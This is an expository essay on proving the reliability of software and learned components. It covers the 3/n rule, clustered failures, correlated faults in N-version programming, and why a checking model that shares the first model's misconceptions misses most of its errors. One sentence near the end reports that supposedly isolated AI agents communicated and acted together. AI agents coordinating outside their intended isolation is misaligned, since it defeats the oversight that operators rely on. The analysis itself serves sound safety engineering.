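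Rina Foygel Barber, Emmanuel Candès and colleagues removed the need for known ratios in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2023). Engineers choose the weights in advance, for example to favour recent images. For independent data, the guarantee weakens by at most twice the weighted average of the total variation distances between each calibration image and the new one. With an error rate of 10% and an average distance of 0.02, the reported set still contains the correct answer with probability at least 86%. This is useful for a component that may be wrong one time in ten or one time in a hundred. For a limit of two errors in a million, with half of it reserved for shift, the average distance would have to be at most 5 × 10⁻⁷, which engineers would have to justify without being able to measure it.

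## Independence between successive inputs

The 3/n rule multiplies the success probabilities of n tests, which is correct only if the tests are independent. Successive inputs to a learned component usually aren't independent. A camera that records 30 images a second produces 3,000 in 100 seconds, each almost identical to the one before. If a network detects the car ahead in one image, it will very probably detect it in the next, so the second success adds little evidence.

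### Why failures cluster

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes successive inputs as a path through the set of all possible inputs. A path that enters the failure region, the set of inputs on which the system fails, often stays there for a while. For example, a car that turns towards the low sun stays in the glare until the road bends, and a network that can't handle glare fails on every image until then. The network may have had no failures before the turn because the path hadn't yet reached the failure region.

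Their follow-up paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), lists other causes. A failure can corrupt data that the program keeps, which makes the next failure more likely. Conditions can also get steadily harder, as when an aircraft flies into a storm. A frozen network that processes each image separately keeps no data that a failure could corrupt, but the software around it may.

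Whether failures cause harm often depends on whether they cluster. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracking software can handle short gaps in detection, but it loses the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. Suppose the detector misses the vehicle in 10% of images. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in 14 particular consecutive images is 10⁻¹⁴. If each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the chance is 0.1 × 0.9¹³, or 2.5%.

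In driving simulations, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that the length of the gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the share of images with a detection. Raising that share above about 75% made no difference. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety case for such detectors, therefore requires a formula that links errors on single images to hazardous sequences. The formula may have to differ with the weather, because weather can change how errors follow one another.

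### The Klotz model

Salako and Zhao use a simple model of clustered failures that J. Klotz published in 1973. Its two parameters are x, the failure probability per demand, and λ, the probability that a demand fails if the previous one failed. Successive demands are independent if λ equals x, while failures and successes both cluster if λ is larger.

These two numbers determine the chance that a failure follows a success, which we can call a. A demand can fail after a failure or after a success, and the total must be x:

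x = x · λ + (1 − x) · a, so a = (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)

For n clean tests, the first demand must succeed, and then a success must follow a success n − 1 times:

P(n clean tests) = (1 − x) · (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹

Suppose x is 0.001 and the engineers run 3,000 tests. The table shows how often a component with this failure probability passes them all. The last column gives the number of tests that would reduce its chance of passing to 5%.

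| λ | Average length of a run of failures | Chance of 3,000 clean tests | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (independent) | 1 | 5% | 3,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 22% | 6,000 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 74% | 30,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 97% | 300,000 |
| 1 | endless | 99.9% | no number is enough |

With λ = 0.9, the engineers need ten times as many tests as the 3/n rule gives. This is a mild case for video, because at 30 images a second a run of ten failures lasts a third of a second, while three seconds of glare would spoil 90 images.

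In the Klotz model, the chance of a failure depends only on the previous result, and λ never changes. As Salako and Zhao acknowledge, the model therefore can't represent failures that recur in a certain season or on a certain route, or software that changes during the tests.

### What a clean record still bounds

Even without independence, a clean record limits how often failures begin. The probability that n tests all succeed is always a product of conditional probabilities:

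P(n clean tests) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) ⋯ (1 − hₙ)

hₜ is the probability that test t fails, given that all earlier tests succeeded. The engineers can say with 95% confidence that the average of the hₜ was below 3/n, by the same argument as for changing test conditions.

In the Klotz model, hₜ equals a for every test after the first. After 3,000 clean tests, the engineers can thus claim that a working component starts to fail less than about once in 1,000 demands. The share of all demands that fail also depends on how long each episode of failure lasts:

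x = a/(a + 1 − λ)

If a is 0.001, the component fails on about 1% of demands when episodes average ten demands, on 9% when they average 100, and on half when they average 1,000. A record with no failures contains no episodes, so engineers can't use it to estimate their length. They have to estimate it another way, for instance by working out how long glare lasts on a typical road or by testing in conditions where the network fails.

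Whether the frequency of failure episodes or the share of failures matters depends on the harm. If a car hits a pedestrian the first time its detector fails, the frequency of episodes matters. Clustering lowers this frequency at a given x, because the same number of failures forms fewer episodes. If a program sorts patients by urgency and each wrong answer endangers a different patient, the share of failures matters. For the stopped vehicle, the safety case depends on the frequency of episodes that last at least 14 images.

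### How much evidence a video contains

Statisticians express the loss of information in clustered data as an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give equally precise results. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for language models, quotes the usual formula from survey research. For clusters of m observations each, the variance of the average is larger than for independent observations by the design effect

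1 + ρ(m − 1)

where ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Suppose a test set contains 100 separate ten-second recordings, each with 300 images.

| Correlation ρ within a recording | Design effect | Effective number of images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30,000 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 7,500 |
| 0.1 | 31 | 970 |
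| 0.5 | 150 | 200 |
| 1 | 300 | 100 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 removes three quarters of the apparent evidence. Recording at 60 images a second would double the number of images without adding any new roads or sunsets.

The design effect measures how precisely the engineers know an average, so it is only a rough guide to what they can conclude from a clean record. In the Klotz model with x = 0.001 and λ = 0.9, 3,000 tests are equivalent to about 160 independent ones for estimating the average, but about 300 for the chance of a clean record. It is safer to count each recording as one test that fails if the network gets any image wrong. If the recordings are independent, the 3/n rule then applies exactly, and 100 clean recordings give an upper bound of 3% on the chance that a recording contains a failure.

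### Pai's twelve images

Pai's sign detector misses a sign only if the network misses at least seven of the sign's twelve images. He allows the network to miss 10% of images, which keeps the component within its limit of 0.0002 if the images are independent.

Pai concedes that the images are a correlated time series and so violate the i.i.d. condition. Although the network has no memory, its outputs are dependent because its inputs are. He still defends the assumption for setting requirements. He considers random misses a tolerable worst case for this purpose because they lie between perfect behaviour and the actual worst case, a network that fails consistently. He adds that engineers must verify the finished component with realistic, dependent data.

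The first part of this defence fails because a network can meet the per-image requirement and still miss images in clusters, which is worse than missing them independently. In the Klotz model, if a network misses 10% of images and half of its misses are immediately followed by another, it misses at least seven of a sign's twelve images with probability 0.011, over 50 times the permitted 0.0002. If it misses either all twelve images of a sign or none, the component misses 10% of signs, 500 times the permitted share.

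The second part of the defence is sound, but it means the engineers have to test whole approaches to signs. They can't verify the component by measuring the miss rate on single images and putting it into Pai's formula. The 3/n rule requires 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign. Pai also calculates that 26,393 independent samples are enough to measure the network's miss probability to within 0.012, with at most a one in 1,000 chance of a larger error. If the twelve images of each approach succeed or fail together, the engineers need 26,393 approaches, or about 317,000 images.

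### Including doubt about independence

An engineer may think that her tests are probably independent without being sure. Salako and Zhao include such doubts through conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only beliefs that she can justify. The method then considers every prior distribution consistent with them and reports the lowest confidence that any of these distributions gives after the tests. In Salako and Zhao's first paper, she states:

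1. a prior distribution for the failure probability x;
2. her probability that successive results are negatively correlated, so that λ is below x;
3. her probability that they are positively correlated, so that λ is above x.

She must also be moderately confident from the start that x is no higher than the required bound b. This confidence must be at least the second number and at most 1 minus the third.

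The method then assumes the worst case, in which positive correlation occurs in components that violate the bound and is perfect (λ = 1). Such a component fails either on every demand or on none, so it passes any number of tests with probability 1 − x. If x is just above 10⁻⁴, this probability is almost 0.9999, even for a billion tests.

For example, the hardwired backup system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station had a target failure probability of 10⁻⁴, and the software-based main system had a target of 10⁻³. Multiplying the two gives the 10⁻⁷ required of the whole protection system, provided the two systems fail independently. Showing with 99% confidence that the backup system meets its target takes about 46,000 tests without a failure, if the tests are independent.

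Salako and Zhao consider three assessors, who initially give the bound a probability of 60%, 63% and 83%. Each also gives a 5% probability to negative correlation and 5% to positive correlation. In all three cases, confidence rises at first, reaches a maximum and then falls towards zero. Applying their formula to the second assessor gives these figures:

| Clean tests | Confidence if tests are independent | Lowest confidence with the doubts |
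|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 79% |
| 20,000 | 95% | 83% |
| 100,000 | 99.998% | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 17% |

A million clean tests thus leave the assessor less confident than she was before testing. If tests are independent, a component with a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵ would almost never pass a million of them, so a clean record is evidence against that failure probability, even though it meets the bound. Under perfect correlation, a clean record is equally likely however long it is, so this explanation gradually displaces the others. The possibility of negative correlation has no noticeable effect, because failures that alternate with successes would soon have shown up.

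Salako and Zhao interpret the decline as a warning that the tests may be too easy or that the testers may be overlooking failures. The warning is sensible, but the decline doesn't mean that the component is becoming more likely to fail on the next demand. If λ is 1, a component that has succeeded once never fails afterwards. The assessor is losing confidence in x, which also counts the runs in which the component fails from the start. For an operator who wants to know whether a working system will keep working, the chance of a failure-free period ahead is a better measure, and Salako and Zhao suggest studying it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method that applies this measure to self-driving cars. The operator expands the cars' use in stages, each supported by a conservative lower bound on the chance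 of a limited period without failure.

### Possible perfection and useful failures

The second paper by Salako and Zhao replaces the full prior distribution with a single probability, that the component meets an engineering goal stricter than the required bound. For example, an assessor might be 75% confident that x is at most 10⁻⁵ when the bound is 10⁻⁴. If she has doubts about independence, her confidence still rises and then falls.

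The result changes if the component could be fault-free. Suppose an assessor is 70% confident that a simple reactor protection system has no faults. Any number of clean tests is consistent with a fault-free system, so they never reduce her confidence in the bound. If she also assigns a 5% probability to positive correlation, her confidence approaches but never exceeds 0.7/(0.7 + 0.05), or 93%, however many tests the system passes. This helps little with learned components, and Salako and Zhao say nobody can expect the software of a self-driving car to be fault-free.

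A small doubt about independence can ruin a claim about the failure probability x. After 100,000 clean tests, an assessor who assumes independence can claim with 99% confidence that x is below 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ if the system might be perfect, or 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ if her goal is only 10⁻⁵. In the second case, if she gives positive correlation a probability of just 0.35%, the bound rises to 0.1. Salako and Zhao call this increase four orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of about 2,100. Clean tests can't reduce her doubt, so once it is too large for 99% confidence, only a very weak bound remains. This bound is the worst case over all beliefs consistent with her statements, and evidence that rules out near-perfect correlation would improve it greatly.

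A few failures can provide such evidence, because λ can't be 1 if a component fails once and then recovers. In the example of self-driving cars, the required bound is 10⁻⁸ fatal events per mile, close to the average for human drivers in the United States. With a few failures on record, the assessor's confidence can eventually approach certainty, whereas a record without failures eventually lowers it. But each additional failure greatly increases the distance the cars have to drive, and consecutive failures increase it more than isolated ones. Fatal events are not an acceptable way to gather this evidence, but failures in a simulator or harmless errors on the road might reveal how long episodes last, if they have the same causes as the dangerous ones.

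### When independence is reasonable

Salako and Zhao accept the independence assumption for systems whose demands are rare and whose software and surroundings return to the same state between demands. A reactor protection system might meet this condition if months pass between demands, each has a different cause and the computer restarts in between. Rare demands can still be dependent, because a blocked pipe that causes one demand may also cause the next if nobody clears it.

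Engineers can also make their tests independent by sampling at random, even when the inputs in use are not independent. If they draw 3,000 images at random from a year of recordings by a whole fleet and the network gets them all right, the 3/n rule bounds the share of that year's images that the network gets wrong, whatever order they came in. Failures will still cluster in use, so if the hazard is a run of misses, the engineers should draw whole approaches instead of single images. The recordings must also cover many drives, because 3,000 images drawn from ten drives test the network only on those ten.

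Another approach is to leave gaps between test images. In the Klotz model with λ = 0.9, the correlation between results falls to about 0.5% after 50 images, so keeping only every fiftieth image makes the tests nearly independent. But fog can last all morning, and images from the same foggy morning remain related however far apart they are, so the gap needs to be longer than the longest-lasting condition that affects failures.

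### Language models and repeated questions

Test questions for language models also come in clusters, such as several questions about one passage or one question translated into several languages. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) measured the effect of this clustering for models from Anthropic, where he works. He compared the usual standard error, which assumes independent questions, with a clustered standard error, which includes the correlations between questions in the same cluster. The last column gives an effective sample size, which is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio of the clustered standard error to the usual one.

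| Test | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error ÷ usual error | Effective number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions on passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H (questions on passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

The ratio varies so much that engineers can't apply one standard correction. They have to measure the correlation on each test.

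Asking a model the same question several times creates clusters too. Miller separates the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions from the uncertainty that comes from randomness in the model's answers. Repeating questions reduces only the uncertainty from random answers. In his example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Two answers per question then reduce the variance of the average score by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. He recommends averaging the answers to each question, then calculating the standard error from these averages.

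Researchers have begun to follow such rules. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one cluster, which groups 195 prompt identifiers into 75 clusters. The software library *evalci* (2026) estimates errors by repeatedly drawing whole clusters at random from the test results. Both approaches need enough clusters. *GYROval* reports a common minimum of about 50, below which clustered standard errors tend to be too small.

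When a model makes no mistakes on a test, the usual and clustered standard errors are both zero, so neither is informative. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) criticises the use of such formulas on small tests. For clustered questions, it recommends a Bayesian method in which each cluster has its own success rate, drawn from a distribution around the overall rate. This method can give a non-zero bound on the failure rate even when the model makes no mistakes, but the bound depends on how much the success rates are assumed to vary between clusters.

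A record with no failures is usually stronger evidence when the prompts are new than when they are repeated. In the earlier example, one question in a hundred is about drug doses, and the model answers those wrongly 5% of the time and all others correctly. The testers can collect 3,000 answers.

| Different questions | Answers to each | Chance that the testers see no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 22% |
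| 600 | 5 | 26% |
| 30 | 100 | 74% |

Collecting five answers per question gives almost as much information here as asking five times as many questions, because failures are rare even on the difficult questions. If the model always gave the same wrong answer to a difficult question, repeating the question would add no information, and 600 questions with five answers each would count as only 600 tests.

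Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model that gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 prompts without giving one. AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts, is larger than this, but Kaur's result requires approximately independent trials. If a set of 520 prompts consisted of 104 requests in five wordings each, and the model treated all five alike, a test with no harmful answers would only support an upper bound of about 3% on the harm rate.

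## Independence between components and between copies

A system can survive the failure of one part if another part can do the same job. To estimate how likely both are to fail, engineers often multiply their failure probabilities. The 10⁻⁷ required of Sizewell B's protection system is such a product. Multiplying greatly reduces the testing needed. Under the 3/n rule, showing 10⁻³ for one part and 10⁻⁴ for the other requires 3,000 and 30,000 failure-free demands, while showing 10⁻⁷ for the whole system requires 30 million.

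For any two parts A and B,

P(both fail) = P(A fails) · P(B fails, given that A fails)

Engineers may use B's ordinary failure probability as the last term only if the failures are independent. Failures from hardware wearing out are often close to independent. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, from a NASA-led experiment, says it is generally accepted that wear-out failures are independent, but warns that the same doesn't follow for software. Even hardware components can share a weakness. An aircraft once crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

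### Twenty-seven versions of one program

That crash is an example from *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), the best-known test of independence in software. Knight and Leveson examined N-version programming, in which separate teams write N versions of a program from the same specification. A computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer.

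Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They had instructions not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

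The versions were good. Six never failed, and the average version failed on 0.07% of inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two inputs eight versions failed at once. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all the same inputs, so it would have been useless as a backup for version 8. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3.

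Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees.

Redundancy still helped. The published counts imply that two versions picked at random failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, compared with about 700 for a single version. A pair was therefore about 54 times as reliable, whereas multiplying the versions' failure probabilities would have predicted nearly 2,000 times. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, note that majority voting among three versions reduced failures about tenfold on average, but that some of the three-version systems were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

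### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students rejected the result. They called the experiment's programming process casual and argued that a disciplined one would have removed most of the faults. In a later UCLA experiment with six versions, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults that the programmers removed before acceptance.

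In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so identical faults are the wrong thing to count. They found no sign that the UCLA experiment had tested for independence. They also object that the experiment's 64-page specification prescribed so much of the design that the versions could hardly differ.

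The evidence on independence favours Knight and Leveson. The NASA-led experiment ran 20 programs from four universities, written by a method close to UCLA's, on 921,000 inputs. The team, which included John Kelly, one of the critics, also rejected independence. However, all these programs were small and written by students, and Knight and Leveson concede that their result may not extend to other software. The experiments show that engineers can't simply assume independence, but they don't provide a correction factor for the next system.

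Another criticism was that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if most versions make the same error, whereas Knight and Leveson counted every case in which a majority failed. They replied that a system that produces no answer has failed too. Who is right depends on whether the system has a safe state. In the Gothenburg area, Swedish State Railways ran two programs and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed, so only matching errors were dangerous. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so getting no answer can also be dangerous.

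### Why separate development is not enough

A simple model by Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explains the shared failures. Some inputs are harder than others, and programmers who never meet still tend to fail on the hard ones. The derivation has four steps:

1. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that teams might write that fail on input x. This is the difficulty of x.
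2. A program picked at random fails on a random input X with probability p = E[θ(X)], the average difficulty.
3. Two separately developed programs are two independent picks, so both fail on a given input x with probability θ(x)².
4. Averaging over the inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ(X)²] = p² + Var(θ(X))

The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Multiplying the individual failure probabilities therefore underestimates the probability of joint failure whenever difficulty varies, even if the teams worked in complete isolation.

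Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two components fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and on no others. Each component then has a failure probability of 0.001, and multiplying the two would give 10⁻⁶ for both failing if their failures were independent overall. If they are independent only among hard inputs, both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 10⁻⁴, which is a hundred times higher. A component fails only on hard inputs, so once one has failed, the other's failure probability is 0.1 instead of 0.001.

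The failure probability of each part is 0.001 in every row of this table. Only the concentration of the failures changes.

| Share of inputs that are hard | Chance that a part fails on a hard input | Chance that both fail | Multiple of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 10⁻⁵ | 10 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 10⁻³ | 1,000 |

In the last row, the second component does not lower the probability of failure. Multiplying the components' failure probabilities underestimates the chance that both fail by a factor of one divided by the share of hard inputs, so the error is largest when hard inputs are rare.

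Adding versions reduces failures less than multiplying their failure probabilities suggests. Eckhardt and Lee invented a plausible distribution of difficulty across inputs, with an average failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴. If versions failed independently, a majority vote among five would fail less than once in 10⁹ inputs, but with varying difficulty it takes 17 versions to reach that rate. If more than half of all programs fail on some input, adding versions makes the vote more likely to fail on that input. For example, when 60% of programs fail on an input, a majority vote fails with probability 0.65 among three versions and about 0.83 among 21.

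These results are averages over all the programs that teams might write. Two particular programs can do better than the average, and they never fail together if their failure regions don't overlap. Engineers have to test the pair to know whether it does, and supporting a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ again takes 30 million demands. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli therefore conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence for the extreme reliability that aircraft need.

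### Deliberately different methods

Teams can also use deliberately different methods, so that the inputs that are hard for one are easy for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend the model to this case by giving each method its own difficulty function. For methods A and B,

P(both fail) = p_A · p_B + Cov(θ_A(X), θ_B(X))

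Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If B tends to succeed where A fails, the pair does better than independence.

Suppose a camera fails on a tenth of scenes with low sun and a radar fails on a tenth of scenes with heavy spray, and each condition occurs in 1% of scenes. If no scene has both conditions, the two sensors never fail together. If a quarter of the low-sun scenes also have heavy spray, both sensors fail with probability 0.0025 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 25 times the product of their separate failure probabilities. To justify using that product, engineers would have to show that at most one scene in 10,000 has both low sun and heavy spray.

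Failures caused by different faults can be negatively correlated. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, 2016) describes an experiment in which researchers could switch known faults on and off in different versions of a nuclear protection program. They measured how often pairs of faults caused failures together, and the correlations ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. Some strongly correlated faults had little or nothing in common. The researchers traced these correlations to operations such as taking a maximum, which hide a wrong intermediate value on many inputs.

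Littlewood and colleagues see no current way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real application. They still expect a pair of parts built by different methods to be more reliable than a pair built by one method, provided the individual parts are equally reliable. If one method is much worse, the mixed pair can fail more often than a pair built by the better method. Majority voting is even less predictable, and in a vote among three parts, using different methods can do worse than using one method throughout.

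### Multiplying by the chance of a fault

There is a case in which multiplication is safe. Zhao builds on a result by Bev Littlewood and John Rushby for a system with a complex channel A and a very simple channel B, either of which can prevent the accident. Suppose engineers know the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it could ever fail in its intended environment. Then

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ P(A fails on the demand) · P(B is imperfect)

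If B is perfect, the system never fails. If B is imperfect, in the worst case it fails whenever A does. The system's failure probability is therefore at most the probability that A fails on a demand multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect. Multiplying them is valid however much the demands differ in difficulty, because whether B contains a fault doesn't depend on which demand arrives. If A fails with probability 10⁻³ and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is 10⁻⁵.

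For a learned component, this suggests pairing a network with a simple rule, such as stopping a vehicle whenever a scanner measures an object within two metres. The network can be channel A but hardly channel B, because nobody can expect it to be free of faults. The scanner can also break, so engineers need a separate estimate for its hardware failures. They are also uncertain about both probabilities, and the same mistaken belief about the environment could make both estimates too low.

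### Ensembles and models that check other models

Separate teams often share a specification, and errors in it are hard to remove. In one early experiment that Zhao reviews, the specification caused 12 of the 104 faults that researchers found, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. For a learned component, the training data largely serves as the specification. Two networks trained on the same images lack examples of the same rare scenes and learn from the same wrong labels.

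The five object detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested were all trained on the same clear daytime images, and all five did much worse at night than in fog. Their scores don't show how often they missed the same person. The day-night difference alone would cause only a modest error in estimating joint failures by multiplying the detectors' failure rates. Even if two detectors failed only at night, and night made up half of all scenes, joint failures would be twice as common as the product. If they failed only in a condition that makes up one scene in 1,000, joint failures could be a thousand times as common as the product.

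An ensemble combines the outputs of several networks by averaging or voting. This can remove errors that differ from network to network, for instance because training started from different random weights, but not errors that most of the networks make. In the example with 1% hard inputs, a vote among three networks fails with probability 2.8 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 10⁻³ for one network and 3 × 10⁻⁶ if the three failed independently.

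Engineers can at least study difficulty more easily for learned components than for programs written by human teams. Littlewood and colleagues considered θ(x) almost impossible to estimate because it would take many separately written programs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made programs so cheap to produce that people are experimenting with many versions again. Developers can also train a hundred small networks and count how many fail on each test image. These counts show which images are hard, but engineers still need just as many images to find the rare hard ones.

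The same problem arises when one language model checks another. Suppose 1% of questions involve a common misconception, and each of two models gets 80% of those wrong and 0.2% of the rest, so each is about 99% accurate. If the second model checks the first by answering the question itself, multiplying their error rates gives a one in 10,000 chance that both are wrong. The true figure is 64 in 10,000, so the checker is wrong on about 64% of the questions that the first model gets wrong. If both have learned the same misconception, their wrong answers will probably agree.

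This also affects testing. If engineers use the second model to check the first one's answers and it detects only 36% of the errors, 3,000 answers without a recorded error give an upper bound of 0.0028 on the error rate instead of 0.001. A checker that uses another method, such as running the code that the first model wrote, may have different weaknesses. Its value depends on how often it catches the first model's actual errors, so the calculation should use that rate rather than the checker's accuracy on ordinary questions.

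### Copies of one network

Two copies of a frozen network give the same answer to the same input, so a second copy offers no protection against the first one's faults. It can help if its input differs slightly. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, in which two copies of the software ran on loosely coupled machines. The pair tolerated 82% of software failures, because many happened only in a particular state that the two machines didn't share. In a separate experiment, researchers reran some of Knight and Leveson's programs on slightly changed versions of inputs that had made them fail. The chance of a second failure ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. Giving the second copy of a network its own camera, a metre from the first, might therefore protect against one kind of error but not another.

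Thousands of vehicles in a fleet run the same weights and share every fault, but they receive different inputs. If a failure requires a rare coincidence on one street, failures will be scattered across the fleet much as if they were independent. Failures cluster when something changes the inputs of many vehicles at once, such as the first snow of the year or a new design of road sign.

Suppose 10,000 cars each meet 100 demands a day, and the probability of failure per demand is one in a million, so the expected number of failures is one a day. If failures are independent, a day with ten or more occurs about once in 25,000 years. Suppose instead that all failures happen on one day in 1,000, when an unusual condition makes a tenth of the cars fail once. The failure probability and the expected number stay the same, but the bad day brings 1,000 failures, which would overwhelm emergency services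 that could handle one crash a day.

A fleet also collects evidence more slowly than you would expect from its mileage. These cars meet three million demands in three days, enough to support a claimed failure probability of one in a million if the demands are independent. But those three days have only a 0.3% chance of including the unusual condition. The operator needs records from many different days and places, which adding cars on the same days doesn't provide.

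The operator could reduce the number of failures on the worst day by running ten different networks on 1,000 cars each. If each network had its own bad day once in 1,000 days, there would be about ten times as many bad days, with 100 failures on each. The expected number of failures would still be one a day. Using ten networks helps only if they have different weaknesses, and engineers would have to test ten networks instead of one.

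Copies that can exchange messages may fail together even when they are given unrelated inputs, because one copy's error can become another's input. The assumption that copies are isolated needs evidence. In August 2026, METR reported that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated and acted together.

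## Smoothness and the shape of the tail

A run of n clean tests supports a failure probability of about 3/n and nothing lower. Engineers who need a lower figure have to extrapolate, which requires a further regularity condition. One candidate is smoothness, where a component that handles one input correctly also handles very similar ones correctly, so each test counts for a whole neighbourhood of inputs. Another is a known tail, where rare, extreme values follow the same distribution as common ones. Engineers can then fit the distribution to the values they have observed and calculate how often extreme ones occur.

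### Two normal distributions and a threshold

Braband and Schäbe show how a known tail works with about the simplest classifier possible. A system measures one number X for each object and decides whether the object belongs to the class "left" or "right". In each class X follows a normal distribution, with mean m_L and standard deviation σ_L for left objects. The system answers "left" if X is at most a threshold z, and "right" otherwise. It therefore misclassifies a left object with probability

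α = 1 − Φ((z − m_L)/σ_L)

where Φ(u) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most u. A similar formula gives the error for right objects. Suppose that only the error for left objects is dangerous.

The engineers don't know m_L and σ_L, so they proceed as follows:

1. They estimate both from a sample of left objects.
2. They replace each estimate with a confidence limit that makes the error larger, here an upper limit. Each limit has a probability γ of being too low.
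3. They calculate α from these limits.
4. They claim a failure probability of α + 2γ, where 2γ allows for a mistake in either limit.

Braband and Schäbe describe these limits in their text, but their printed formulas for the means use the opposite limits, which would understate the error. They also acknowledge that treating γ as the probability of a wrong limit is a Bayesian interpretation that requires a suitable prior.

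SIL 1 permits a failure probability of up to 0.1 per demand. Braband and Schäbe allocate half of this to the hardware and half to the algorithm, then split the algorithm's 0.05 into α = 0.025 and 2γ = 0.025.

Suppose the sample contains 100 left objects with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If these values were exact, a threshold of 1.96 would give α = 0.025. The confidence limits raise the mean to 0.23 and the standard deviation to 1.19, so the threshold has to be 2.56. For SIL 4, where the limit is 10⁻⁴, the same split requires a threshold of about 6.1. But the largest of 100 normal values is typically only about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The engineers have no data near 6.1, so the claim depends entirely on the assumption that the normal distribution continues that far.

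### The same mean and spread with a heavier tail

Braband and Schäbe call their example academic because it assumes that the engineers know the true model. To see how much this assumption matters, we can replace the normal distribution with a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The t distribution is also symmetric and bell-shaped, but it produces extreme values more often. The table compares the two after scaling the t distribution to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

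| Threshold | Error with a normal distribution | Error with the t distribution | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.020 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 6.9 × 10⁻³ | 5 |
| 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻³ | about 100 |
| 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | about 5,600 |
| 6 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁴ | about 960,000 |

At a threshold of 2, where a small sample still contains some data, the distributions give nearly the same error. At the SIL 4 threshold of 6.1, the t distribution gives an error of about 9 × 10⁻⁴, nine times the SIL 4 limit. The confidence limits don't prevent this because they allow for mistakes about the mean and standard deviation but not about the shape of the distribution.

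The engineers could catch this particular mistake with more data. A sample of 1,000 objects has a 95% chance of including a value above 4 under the t distribution, compared with 3% under the normal one. Rarer departures are harder to find. Suppose one measurement in 10,000 comes from a dirty sensor and has a standard deviation of 10. The chance of exceeding 6 is then 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁹, but a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing no such measurement. The engineers would need about 30,000 measurements for a 95% chance of including one. Checking the tail against data therefore has the same limit as testing the component directly. Beyond that limit, engineers need a physical reason why the measurements have the assumed distribution.

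### A challenge in two dimensions

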